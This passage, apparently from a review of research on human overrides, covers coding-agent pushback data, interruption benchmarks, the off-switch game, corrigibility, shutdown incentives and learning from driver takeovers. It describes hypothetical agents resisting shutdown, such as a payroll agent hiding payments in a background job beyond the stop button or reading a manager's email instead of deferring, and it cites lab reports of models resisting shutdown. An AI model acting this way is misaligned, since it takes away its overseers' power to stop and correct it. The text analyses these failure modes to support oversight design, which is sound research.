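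The researchers distinguish three kinds of pushback. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the work, for example by pointing out a data field the agent overlooked. In a rejection, the user undoes or refuses the work. In one case, the user reverted code the agent had already committed to the project and asked for a completely different approach. In a failure report, the user tells the agent that the result doesn't work, as when an agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken.

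A failure report usually means the machine made an error, and a correction often means the user has information the agent lacks. Rejections are harder to interpret because the user may dislike the style, have a new goal or be wrong about the code.

What happened just before and after an interruption can help show why the user stopped the agent. One user asked for a change to a project's README, the file that introduces the project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, so the goal had clearly not changed. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was presenting a finished plan, though this step makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. Someone who interrupts at that point is probably objecting to the plan, because the agent hasn't written any code yet.

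Changed goals seem to account for a fairly small share of the friction. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent pursues it. "Mind changers", who change the goal partway through, appeared in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and in 8.0% of the other sessions.

These numbers are approximate. A language model assigned the labels, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking them at face value. About 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The collection may also omit sessions in which the user gave up on the agent's work entirely, so some of the strongest objections are probably missing.

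The collection also shows why it is risky to treat unchanged code as approved code. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues leave open whether the agent's work was better or users checked it less carefully. But the code from the agent-written sessions also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as the jointly written code, so less careful checking seems to be at least part of the explanation. A developer who counted every surviving line as a sign of satisfaction would be training the agent to satisfy users who hadn't checked its work carefully.

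### When the goal changes midway

Even a clearly explained override is useful only if the agent can act on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tests whether agents can, using InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on websites that include a shop, a map and a discussion forum. The user's first request is incomplete, wrong or too strict. By default, the user sends a message that fixes it when the agent has taken about 60% of the steps it would otherwise have taken.

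An addition supplies a missing detail, such as the starting point for a route. A revision corrects a mistake, such as the wrong date. A retraction drops a requirement, such as a product having to be blue. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed the way the user finally wanted, calculated from the published task counts. The figures in brackets are for runs in which the message never arrived.

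| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

The messages clearly helped, and most of the gain came within about ten actions. Revisions mattered most, because an agent that keeps using the wrong date almost never gets the right result. An agent that misses a retraction may still succeed. If the user drops a request for a blue product, for example, the right product may still happen to be blue.

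The best model still failed on nearly half the tasks. Some of those failures probably have little to do with the interruption, because the tasks are long and the comparison runs never received the complete request. All six models date from 2025, so current agents probably do better.

In one failure that Zou and colleagues describe, a user asked whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University would be quicker, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a place in Pittsburgh. The agent read the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. Another agent succeeded by changing the field and having the map recalculate before it answered. An agent can understand a change of mind and still fail because its earlier actions are still in effect.

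Users who kept supplying missing information generally got better results. In a separate test with up to three messages, Opus 4.5 completed 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three. DeepSeek did not improve with the third. The researchers also varied the timing of a single message, but their table gives identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four points, which is almost certainly a copying error. Opus, whose figures look sound, did somewhat better with late messages (57%) than with very early ones (47%).

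### How to find the reason

The most direct way to learn what the driver wants is to ask her. Suppose the car asks after her first override whether she generally wants more room, and drivers answer such questions correctly nine times out of ten. A yes would multiply the odds of "cautious" by nine, which is more than the override did. A no would lower the probability from 86% to 40%.

The question has to wait until the danger has passed, and it should be easy to answer. Herrmann suggests a good model, an office coffee machine that lets people choose whether an adjustment applies to one cup or all future cups. The plant operator could similarly choose between "this pump only", "all pumps" and "just testing". One tap would separate several of her possible reasons, but no menu can show that she is mistaken.

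A program can also calculate which question to ask to learn the most. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, the program learned best when it first asked for complete demonstrations and then, once only details remained, asked the user to compare two paths. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations, comparisons and physical corrections, and can either wait for feedback or ask for it. In simulations and a user study, it learned tasks more accurately than robots using earlier methods, especially when its objective was new or unexpected.

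In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users objected in half of them. It should probably ask more often, but not before every step. People who approve permission prompts by reflex would soon answer questions the same way, so a question is worth asking only if the answer would change what the machine does.

Software can often use context to interpret an override instead of asking the driver. Suppose an oncoming van makes almost everyone more careful, so that a cautious driver brakes in 35% of such approaches and a relaxed one in 25%. One override then raises the probability that the driver is cautious from 50% to only 58%, instead of 86%. Software that ignores the van will mistake a reaction to traffic for a trait of the driver. Recording the surroundings of an override is therefore at least as important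 as recording the override itself.

The remaining method is to wait for the driver to override again. A second override raises the odds to 36:1, a probability of 97%, but only if the two are independent. If the same sick child caused both, the second adds almost nothing. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) makes a related point about robots. One correction may be enough in a simple task, but people often make several connected corrections in an intricate one, and a robot that interprets each separately can miss what the corrections were meant to achieve together.

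Waiting also means the person has to put up with the same problem more than once. That is acceptable when the problem is weak coffee, but when a car may have failed to detect a cyclist, a single override should be enough to start an investigation. For matters of taste, a reasonable default is to follow the override at once for the rest of the trip or task, and to change the permanent setting only after the user confirms the change or repeats the override in different circumstances.

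### When a passing wish becomes a setting

The main objection to this approach is that people override machines for momentary reasons, and software that infers a lasting preference can make a mistake permanent. In the driver example, the software puts the probability of "cautious" at 86% after one override and starts keeping a larger distance. Close approaches become rare, so the ten uneventful ones that would have lowered the estimate to 22% never happen, and it stays at 86%.

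The driver could still correct the error by pressing the accelerator, but she may not bother, or may assume that the car has a good reason for hanging back. If the software treats her inaction as approval, it will reinforce the error.

This objection rules out permanent changes based on a single unexplained override. It doesn't rule out learning altogether, because people would have to correct a machine that never learns in the same way every day. Losey and colleagues note that what people want from a robot can vary from task to task and even from day to day, so old evidence should lose weight. A simple way to do this is to take the square root of the odds every month. The 86% from one override would then fall to 71% after a month and 61% after two, unless new evidence supported it.

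A machine can also return to its standard behaviour occasionally to check whether the user still objects. This is harmless for a coffee machine, but a car shouldn't pass close to a cyclist to find out whether its driver still minds. It would have to ask the driver instead.

Learning from overrides requires more caution on shared machines, because a change based on one person's correction can surprise someone else. Herrmann argues that the next person at the coffee machine should be able to rely on the usual amounts of coffee and water. If almost everyone adds water, that is a good reason to change the standard setting, but one person who adds it every morning should get a personal setting or keep turning the knob.

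There are some preferences that autonomous systems should never adopt, however consistently people express them. A driver who presses the accelerator whenever the car leaves a safe gap has a clear and stable preference for a smaller one, but the car should still not learn to tailgate. Jeon and colleagues warn that adapting to users takes control away from designers, who may need to set limits in advance for safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars. They add that a program with a wrong model of people can learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

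## Why a machine should accept being overridden

A car that learned to tailgate would be following its driver's wishes too closely, but a machine can also resist its user's wishes by treating an override as an obstacle to its goal. Suppose the payroll agent earns one point for every employee it pays. If the manager stops it after 400 of the 900 payments, it misses 500 points, so a plan that keeps her from stopping it scores higher. It might start the payments as a background job that the stop button doesn't reach. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so even an agent with no survival instinct can choose such a plan if it has a goal and can find a way round the button.

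The problem of machines resisting override arises in systems that can influence their own controls or the people who use them. Thermostats don't have this problem, and neither do most cars, whose software cannot plan around the brake pedal. Some language models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, although Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this weak evidence of how models would respond to a clear and well-explained request in an emergency.

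### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine serves its own goal best by leaving the switch alone. In their model, a robot is considering one action and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

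The action's value to the person is *U*, which is negative if the action does harm, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximize value for the person, but it has only probabilities for *U*, while the person knows *U*. Acting at once is therefore worth the average, E[*U*]. A robot that ignores the person can get at most max(E[*U*], 0), by acting if the average is positive and switching itself off if it is negative.

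Now suppose the person is rational, so she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring then produces *U* in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(*U*, 0). In every single case, that is at least as much as *U* and at least as much as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad.

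For example, suppose an action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. The difference of 1.8 is the average harm the person prevents.

This works only because the person's decision depends on *U*. If a power cut stopped the robot half the time, whatever it was doing, waiting would be worth only 0.5. The robot would then have a reason to protect itself from power cuts but not from its user. Thorstad makes a similar point about his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine that normally scores higher by running can score higher by stopping once someone asks it to, because the request is evidence that something is wrong.

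### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. If the person errs with probability *e* in either direction, deferring is worth:

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 4 − 0.3 × *e* × 6 = 2.8 − 4.6*e*

This stays above 1.0, the value of acting at once, as long as *e* is below about 39%. That limit is generous, but it falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

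| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect person | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |

In the last row, deferring gains only 0.06 even with a perfect person, so a small penalty for taking up her time would cancel the gain. A robot that is completely certain about *U* has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, proved that in two models of an imperfect person, the robot stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants.

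Mistaken stops, rather than missed bad actions, give a robot a reason to bypass its user. If she approves everything, the result is the same as if the robot had acted at once, apart from the delay. Even a user who catches only 13.6% of bad actions, as the testers of Claude Code did, makes deferring worthwhile in the first row, provided she wrongly stops fewer than about 9% of good ones. This is awkward for designers, because a careful supervisor who stops an action whenever she is in doubt will also stop more good ones.

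A fixed error rate is also crude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs less often when more is at stake. They use the same kind of formula that Jeon and colleagues use to interpret overrides. With a reliability *β* of 0.5, she wrongly stops the +4 action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the −6 action 5% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth 2.38.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Putting a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

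An extremely uncertain robot can't tell good actions from bad ones, so it won't propose useful ones. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Suppose the payroll agent could disable the stop button, read the manager's emails to find out what she wants, and then decide. If the emails settled the question, this would be worth the full 2.8, whereas deferring to a manager who errs 10% of the time is worth 2.34. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how uncertain the agent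 is and what else it can find out. An agent with broad access to its user's files therefore has less reason to wait for her answer, which is another reason for narrow permissions.

### What obedience costs

A robot that always obeys people will repeat their mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and then does what best fits that estimate. The paper defines the autonomy advantage as the average extra value the second robot produces. If its model of the person is correct, the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better whenever the person isn't perfectly rational.

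The drawback is that a robot can only improve on an order by disobeying it. As the second robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway. Less rational people eventually gain the most from such a robot, but they have to wait longer because their orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

This depends on the robot considering everything the person cares about. For example, if a car's model leaves out comfort, the car may treat a driver's braking for a carsick child as mistakes and start to discount it. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage over a blindly obedient robot. Designers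 should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period. In one simulation, the robot obeyed its first ten orders even when it calculated that another action was better, and checked how well its model could explain them. If the model often failed to explain the orders, the robot kept obeying. This worked better than trusting a model with missing features, and did no worse in the long run when the model was complete.

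They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience". That seems right, and the case is strongest for orders to stop. A car that ignores a bad instruction to turn left may save its owner a detour, but if it wrongly ignores an instruction to brake, she may have no other way to correct it.

### When the program itself is wrong

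The off-switch game also assumes that the robot's program is correct apart from its uncertainty about *U*. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what happens if it isn't. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the game.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, which turns the −50 into +54. A faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. The person then loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the person would be better off without the robot.

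Code that shuts the robot down on command, without consulting its goals, lets the person order the safe action and stop any robot that starts the risky one. She gets 1 from each of the nine sound robots and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot decides whether to follow it. The faulty robot may correctly interpret the instruction as evidence, but every possibility its program considers favours carrying on.

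Even that fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the button works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a robot without the fault would also shut down and do nothing useful. Carey also tries giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing from that point. This works if the detour slightly reduces the robot's reward, but not if the detour slightly increases it, for example because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

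Carey's objection rules out relying on uncertainty alone. People most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, which is also when the argument for deferring may no longer hold. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides everything else the robot does. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. The emergency stop on a factory machine follows the same principle, but a robot, unlike a factory machine, might be able to plan a way around its off switch.

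### When each side knows something different

A sound robot may also have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code; not running it is worth 0.

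| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average over all four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses modern code on version 1.0, avoiding the crash worth −5, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

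Both plans are worse than having the assistant tell her which code it has. She can then make the right choice every time, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best plans whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. An agent that asks for approval should therefore show its user what it has observed, because otherwise it may serve her better by not asking.

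However, partial improvements can reduce the user's chances to intervene. In a second version of the example, the user sees only the first digit of her version number, and the assistant's best plan is always to ask. If she sees the whole number, its best plan is to run one type of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33, but she gets fewer chances to intervene. Allowing the assistant to send a few more messages can have the same effect. Designers who want people to keep the power to override can't assume that better information will preserve it.

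### Making correction a requirement

The alternative is to require the machine to accept correction, whatever its other goals imply. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system at least tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure that any systems it builds are correctable too.

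Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty would make an AI accept being overridden. They imagined an AI meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure how. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, because the AI would have an incentive to look for forms of manipulation that the penalties didn't cover.

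Researchers studied a small part of the problem, a shutdown button, and found even that hard. Suppose the payroll agent expects 900 points if it finishes its work. If it gets 100 points for shutting down when someone presses the button, it has an incentive to prevent the press. If it gets 2,000, it has an incentive to provoke one, perhaps by doing something alarming. A compromise is to give it 900 points for shutting down and adjust that number whenever the score it expects from finishing its work changes. Researchers call this utility indifference, because the agent then gains nothing by changing the chance of a press.

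Soares and colleagues found two flaws in the form of indifference they analysed. One is that the agent has no reason to preserve the button's effect. For example, if it writes software to run heavy machinery, it won't go to even the slightest trouble to make the machinery stop on command.

The second flaw is that the agent can have a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Its compensation for shutting down equals the score it expects if the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so that score is 10. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A more powerful agent with the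 same flaw could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

Designers still have to define a safe state, whatever goal they give an AI. An AI constructing a building can't simply let go of its machinery when told to stop, but if it first had to take down everything it had built, parts of the AI could keep running for days.

### Proposals from 2024 to 2026

Several newer proposals give the stop command strict priority over the task. If an agent loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop, a task worth 1,001 still justifies ignoring it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank obeying the command above any amount of task value. This priority applies only when the person has given the command, so the agent has no reason to shut down unasked. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to govern AI agents, points out that this works only if the surrounding systems can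 cope with the move to a safe state.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The task reward has an upper limit, so large finite weights on the other objectives are enough to keep it in last place. Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives defers in a one-step version of the off-switch game, and that the probability of failure stays limited if the agent learns them with small errors.

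The proof is useful, but part of the result follows from the set-up. The top objective gives the agent +1 for waiting and −1 for acting, so it asks every time, which encourages people to approve by reflex. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. The guarantee of benefit holds only if the supervisor presses the switch whenever stopping would be better, which real supervisors often fail to do.

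Another approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that compare outcomes only if they last equally long, and researchers have trained simple agents of this kind in small grid worlds. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. In one example, an agent can press a button to get three more moves and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press it, while an indifferent one chooses at random and often misses the coin. The loss of usefulness could be large in work that depends on finishing a long job.

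*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the primary goal. An AI that escaped its other limits would then presumably switch itself off. The main worry is that such an AI might threaten people or cause damage to make them shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this, but the risk is still a concern in any system that controls a vehicle.

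*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows how to convert almost any goal into a corrigible version. The agent predicts the reward each action would bring if it could block changes to its goal at no cost. It then picks the action with the highest predicted reward, without planning for the long-term effects of that choice, so it gains nothing by blocking changes. Hudson proves that such goals give an agent an incentive to allow overrides in the middle of an action. Tests so far cover only grid worlds and language models that receive the goal in a prompt, not physical robots such as those in warehouses.

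None of these proposals justifies relying on the agent's cooperation alone. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, an agent chooses whether to act or ask while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it, and the person can override it only if it asks. That restriction may be acceptable when an agent drafts a report, but not when it moves money or drives. *The Law of Stop* argues for permissions that limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, and for outside controls that work without its consent. These are the sounder priority for now, but a good incentive to accept correction is still worth having, because an agent looking for a way round its controls may eventually find one.

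### Interruptions during learning

A machine can also learn to avoid overrides without any planning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually estimates how much each action is worth. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside now brings an average reward of only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the worker only wanted to keep it dry.

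Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to choose the actions that would be best if it were never interrupted again. They first build the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour rather than as something that happens to it. When it rains, the worker's signal forces the robot to choose "stand still" instead of "carry the box".

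Whether this removes the bias depends on how the program updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both use this rule:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (reward + *γ* × value of the next action)

Here *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *γ* makes later rewards count for slightly less. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the value of the next action the robot takes, even if somebody forces that action on it.

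Suppose *γ* is 0.9, carrying a box is worth 1, standing still is worth 0, and stepping outside earns nothing by itself. Under Q-learning, stepping outside is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot keeps going out. Under Sarsa, half the next actions are forced and worth 0, so stepping outside is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, less than sorting, and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, it updates its estimate using an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

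Their proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so the button can't work every time during learning. In one schedule that meets this requirement, a press takes effect 90% of the time after the robot has been in a situation 100 times, and 99% of the time after 10,000. That is unacceptable for an emergency stop, which has to work from the first day. A company would do better to train the robot in simulation, or to let the button work every time and accept that the robot may learn less well.

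*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, notes that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible without modification. These methods adjust the policy directly, and developers commonly use them to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods would be easy to fix. They also pointed out that some interruptions should affect what a robot does. If the warehouse shuts its robots down at 2 a.m. every night, a robot shouldn't set off for a heavy box at 1:58.

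Safe interruptibility keeps a machine from learning from stops, which conflicts with the off-switch game, where the machine accepts a stop because it learns from it. A robot should learn nothing from the stop if a worker brought it in because of rain, but it should learn from the stop if she saw it crushing boxes, and it can't tell the reason from the button press alone.

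## Training a system on its overrides

The simplest way to train a robot or a car is to have it copy people, which researchers call behavioural cloning. A computer records the sensor readings and an expert's actions while the expert does the task, and a neural network learns to predict the actions from the readings. This method needs no overrides, but it often fails in a way that overrides can correct.

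### Where copying fails

Suppose a network has learned to drive from recordings of someone who always keeps to the middle of the lane. It almost always steers correctly, but occasionally a small error puts the car half a metre to the right. The driver never went there, so the recordings contain no example of getting back. The network's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further.

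Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast such errors can add up. Let *ε* be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in the situations the expert met, let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost at most 1. The extra cost, compared with the expert's, can then grow as large as:

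*T*² × *ε*

The square appears because an error can happen at any of the *T* steps and can spoil up to *T* steps after it. With *ε* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so a policy that matches the expert 99% of the time might still get every step wrong. A policy that never recovers from its first error would do somewhat better. It has a 63% chance of making an error within 100 steps and gets about 37 steps wrong on average.

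Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") that collects the missing examples:

1. The expert does the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy does the task, mistakes included, and the expert labels every situation it gets into with the right action.
3. A new policy learns from all the data collected so far.
4. The cycle repeats, and the developers keep the policy that performs best.

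With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most *u* × *T* × *ε* plus a constant, where *u* is the extra cost of one wrong action if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, *u* is about 1, and the same numbers give 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 instead of 100.

That comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its *ε* is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, which are often harder than those the expert reaches. The guarantee also depends on *u*. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. DAgger is therefore better suited to recoverable errors, such as drifting in a lane, than to errors such as pulling out in front of a lorry.

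### Giving the person the wheel

In DAgger, people label how they would steer a car that they do not fully control. In the basic version, the expert's labels have no effect on the car, and in another version, a weighted random choice at each step determines whether the car follows the expert or the policy being trained. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argued that this lack of full control makes the labels worse, because people steer by feeling how the car responds. DAgger also leaves a partly trained policy in control of a moving car.

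In HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), the policy drives until the person decides to take over, and the person then has full control until they hand it back. The computer keeps the sensor readings and the person's actions from the takeover, and discards the stretches the policy drove. It labels each situation with what the person did and doesn't try to infer a reward function behind those actions. After each round, the whole policy trains again on the old and new data.

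Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. The policy started with 10,000 recorded actions and got about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the policy trained by plain copying collided once and left the road six times. They warned that there was too little driving to draw firm conclusions.

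They also used the takeovers to estimate when the policy should not be trusted. The policy consisted of several networks, and its "doubt" was the amount by which their outputs differed. The computer logged the doubt at every takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of the log. In simulation, the policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. Takeovers can therefore help identify where a system is unreliable, even if it learns little from the person's driving.

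Kelly and colleagues acknowledged that HG-DAgger suits only tasks where the expert can recognise danger and react quickly. Many drivers can't do this, and their delayed reactions affect the training data.

### An error at second 7, a takeover at second 10

Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h comes up behind a cyclist doing 18 km/h, so the gap shrinks by 15 metres every second. At second 7 the gap is 75 metres and the car should start to slow down, but it doesn't. The driver notices late and brakes at second 10, when the gap is 30 metres. If the car had started braking at second 7, a gentle 1.5 m/s² would have been enough to match the cyclist's speed just in time. Because the driver starts at second 10, they have to brake at 3.75 m/s² for four seconds.

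If the car records ten samples a second, the driver's braking adds 40 samples. The three seconds before it add another 30, in which the car holds its speed while the gap to the cyclist shrinks from 75 metres to 30. If the developers treat those 30 samples as good behaviour, the policy learns to copy the driver's late reaction, holding its speed until the cyclist is 30 metres away and then braking hard.

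The bad samples also distort what a network learns from good ones. Suppose another driver in the same situation braked on time, at 1.5 m/s². A network trained on equal amounts of both recordings will often learn the average, 0.75 m/s². At that rate the car would need 150 metres to slow to the cyclist's speed, but it has only 75 metres.

Leaving seconds 7 to 10 out of the training data, as HG-DAgger does, avoids the false lesson. But the policy still has no example of braking gently at 75 metres, only of braking hard at 30.

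*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents Expert Intervention Learning, a method that also learns from the driving that the person didn't correct. The policy's behaviour was presumably good enough while the person left it alone, but not in the moments just before the person took over. The method records both kinds of driving, along with the person's actions, and turns them into limits on the score that the learner gives each action. In a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

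The developers still have to choose how much of the driving before an override to label as bad. If they choose one second, the method counts the bad driving from seconds 7 to 9 as good. If they choose five, it penalises two seconds of good driving.

Other methods change how much each sample counts. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, a 2020 paper on robot arms, noted that people tend to take over when the robot has trouble with a difficult part of the task and hand back control afterward. Its training method therefore gives extra weight to samples from the takeovers. If these make up 5% of the samples and the developers want them to have half the influence, each takeover sample has to count 19 times as much as an ordinary one.

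Sirius, published by Liu and colleagues in 2023, also uses a sample's timing relative to a takeover. It gives more weight to the person's corrections and less to the robot's actions just before them, then retrains the policy on the reweighted data. Liu and colleagues reported a 27% gain in success over earlier methods on real robots. In the cyclist example, this would remove most of the harm from seconds 7 to 10 if the window of discounted actions were long enough. Like HG-DAgger, though, it would not show the policy what to do instead.

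### What delay costs

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much late takeovers harm training. They used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on three equally large sets of corrections with different delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Runs ended early roughly three times as often with long delays as with short ones. The humanoid is too hard for people to control, so a program decided when to intervene. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of delay from other human weaknesses.

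Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to intervene later as a policy improves, because they start to trust it to recover by itself. Their corrections would then become less useful just as the remaining errors become rarer and harder to find.

Their remedy is to ask the supervisor, during or after the drive, how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (the policy has made a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash has happened or is unavoidable). A program then compares pairs of driving stretches. A stretch that led to a takeover must have contained more error than one that didn't, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to the takeover. From many such pairs, the program estimates how much error each action adds in each situation, so nobody has to decide exactly when the error began. The policy trains on the person's actions where there are any, and elsewhere learns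 to keep the estimated error low.

People supervised the policies in three simple traffic simulations. The table shows how often the trained policies crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Motorway | Roundabout | Left turn at a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 34% | 24% | 40% |

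The gain was large on the motorway and small at the junction, where other vehicles often crashed and blocked the road. The motorway policy also learned from more than 2,200 takeovers and from extra unsupervised drives in which every crash counted as a late takeover. Without those drives, its failure rate was 50%.

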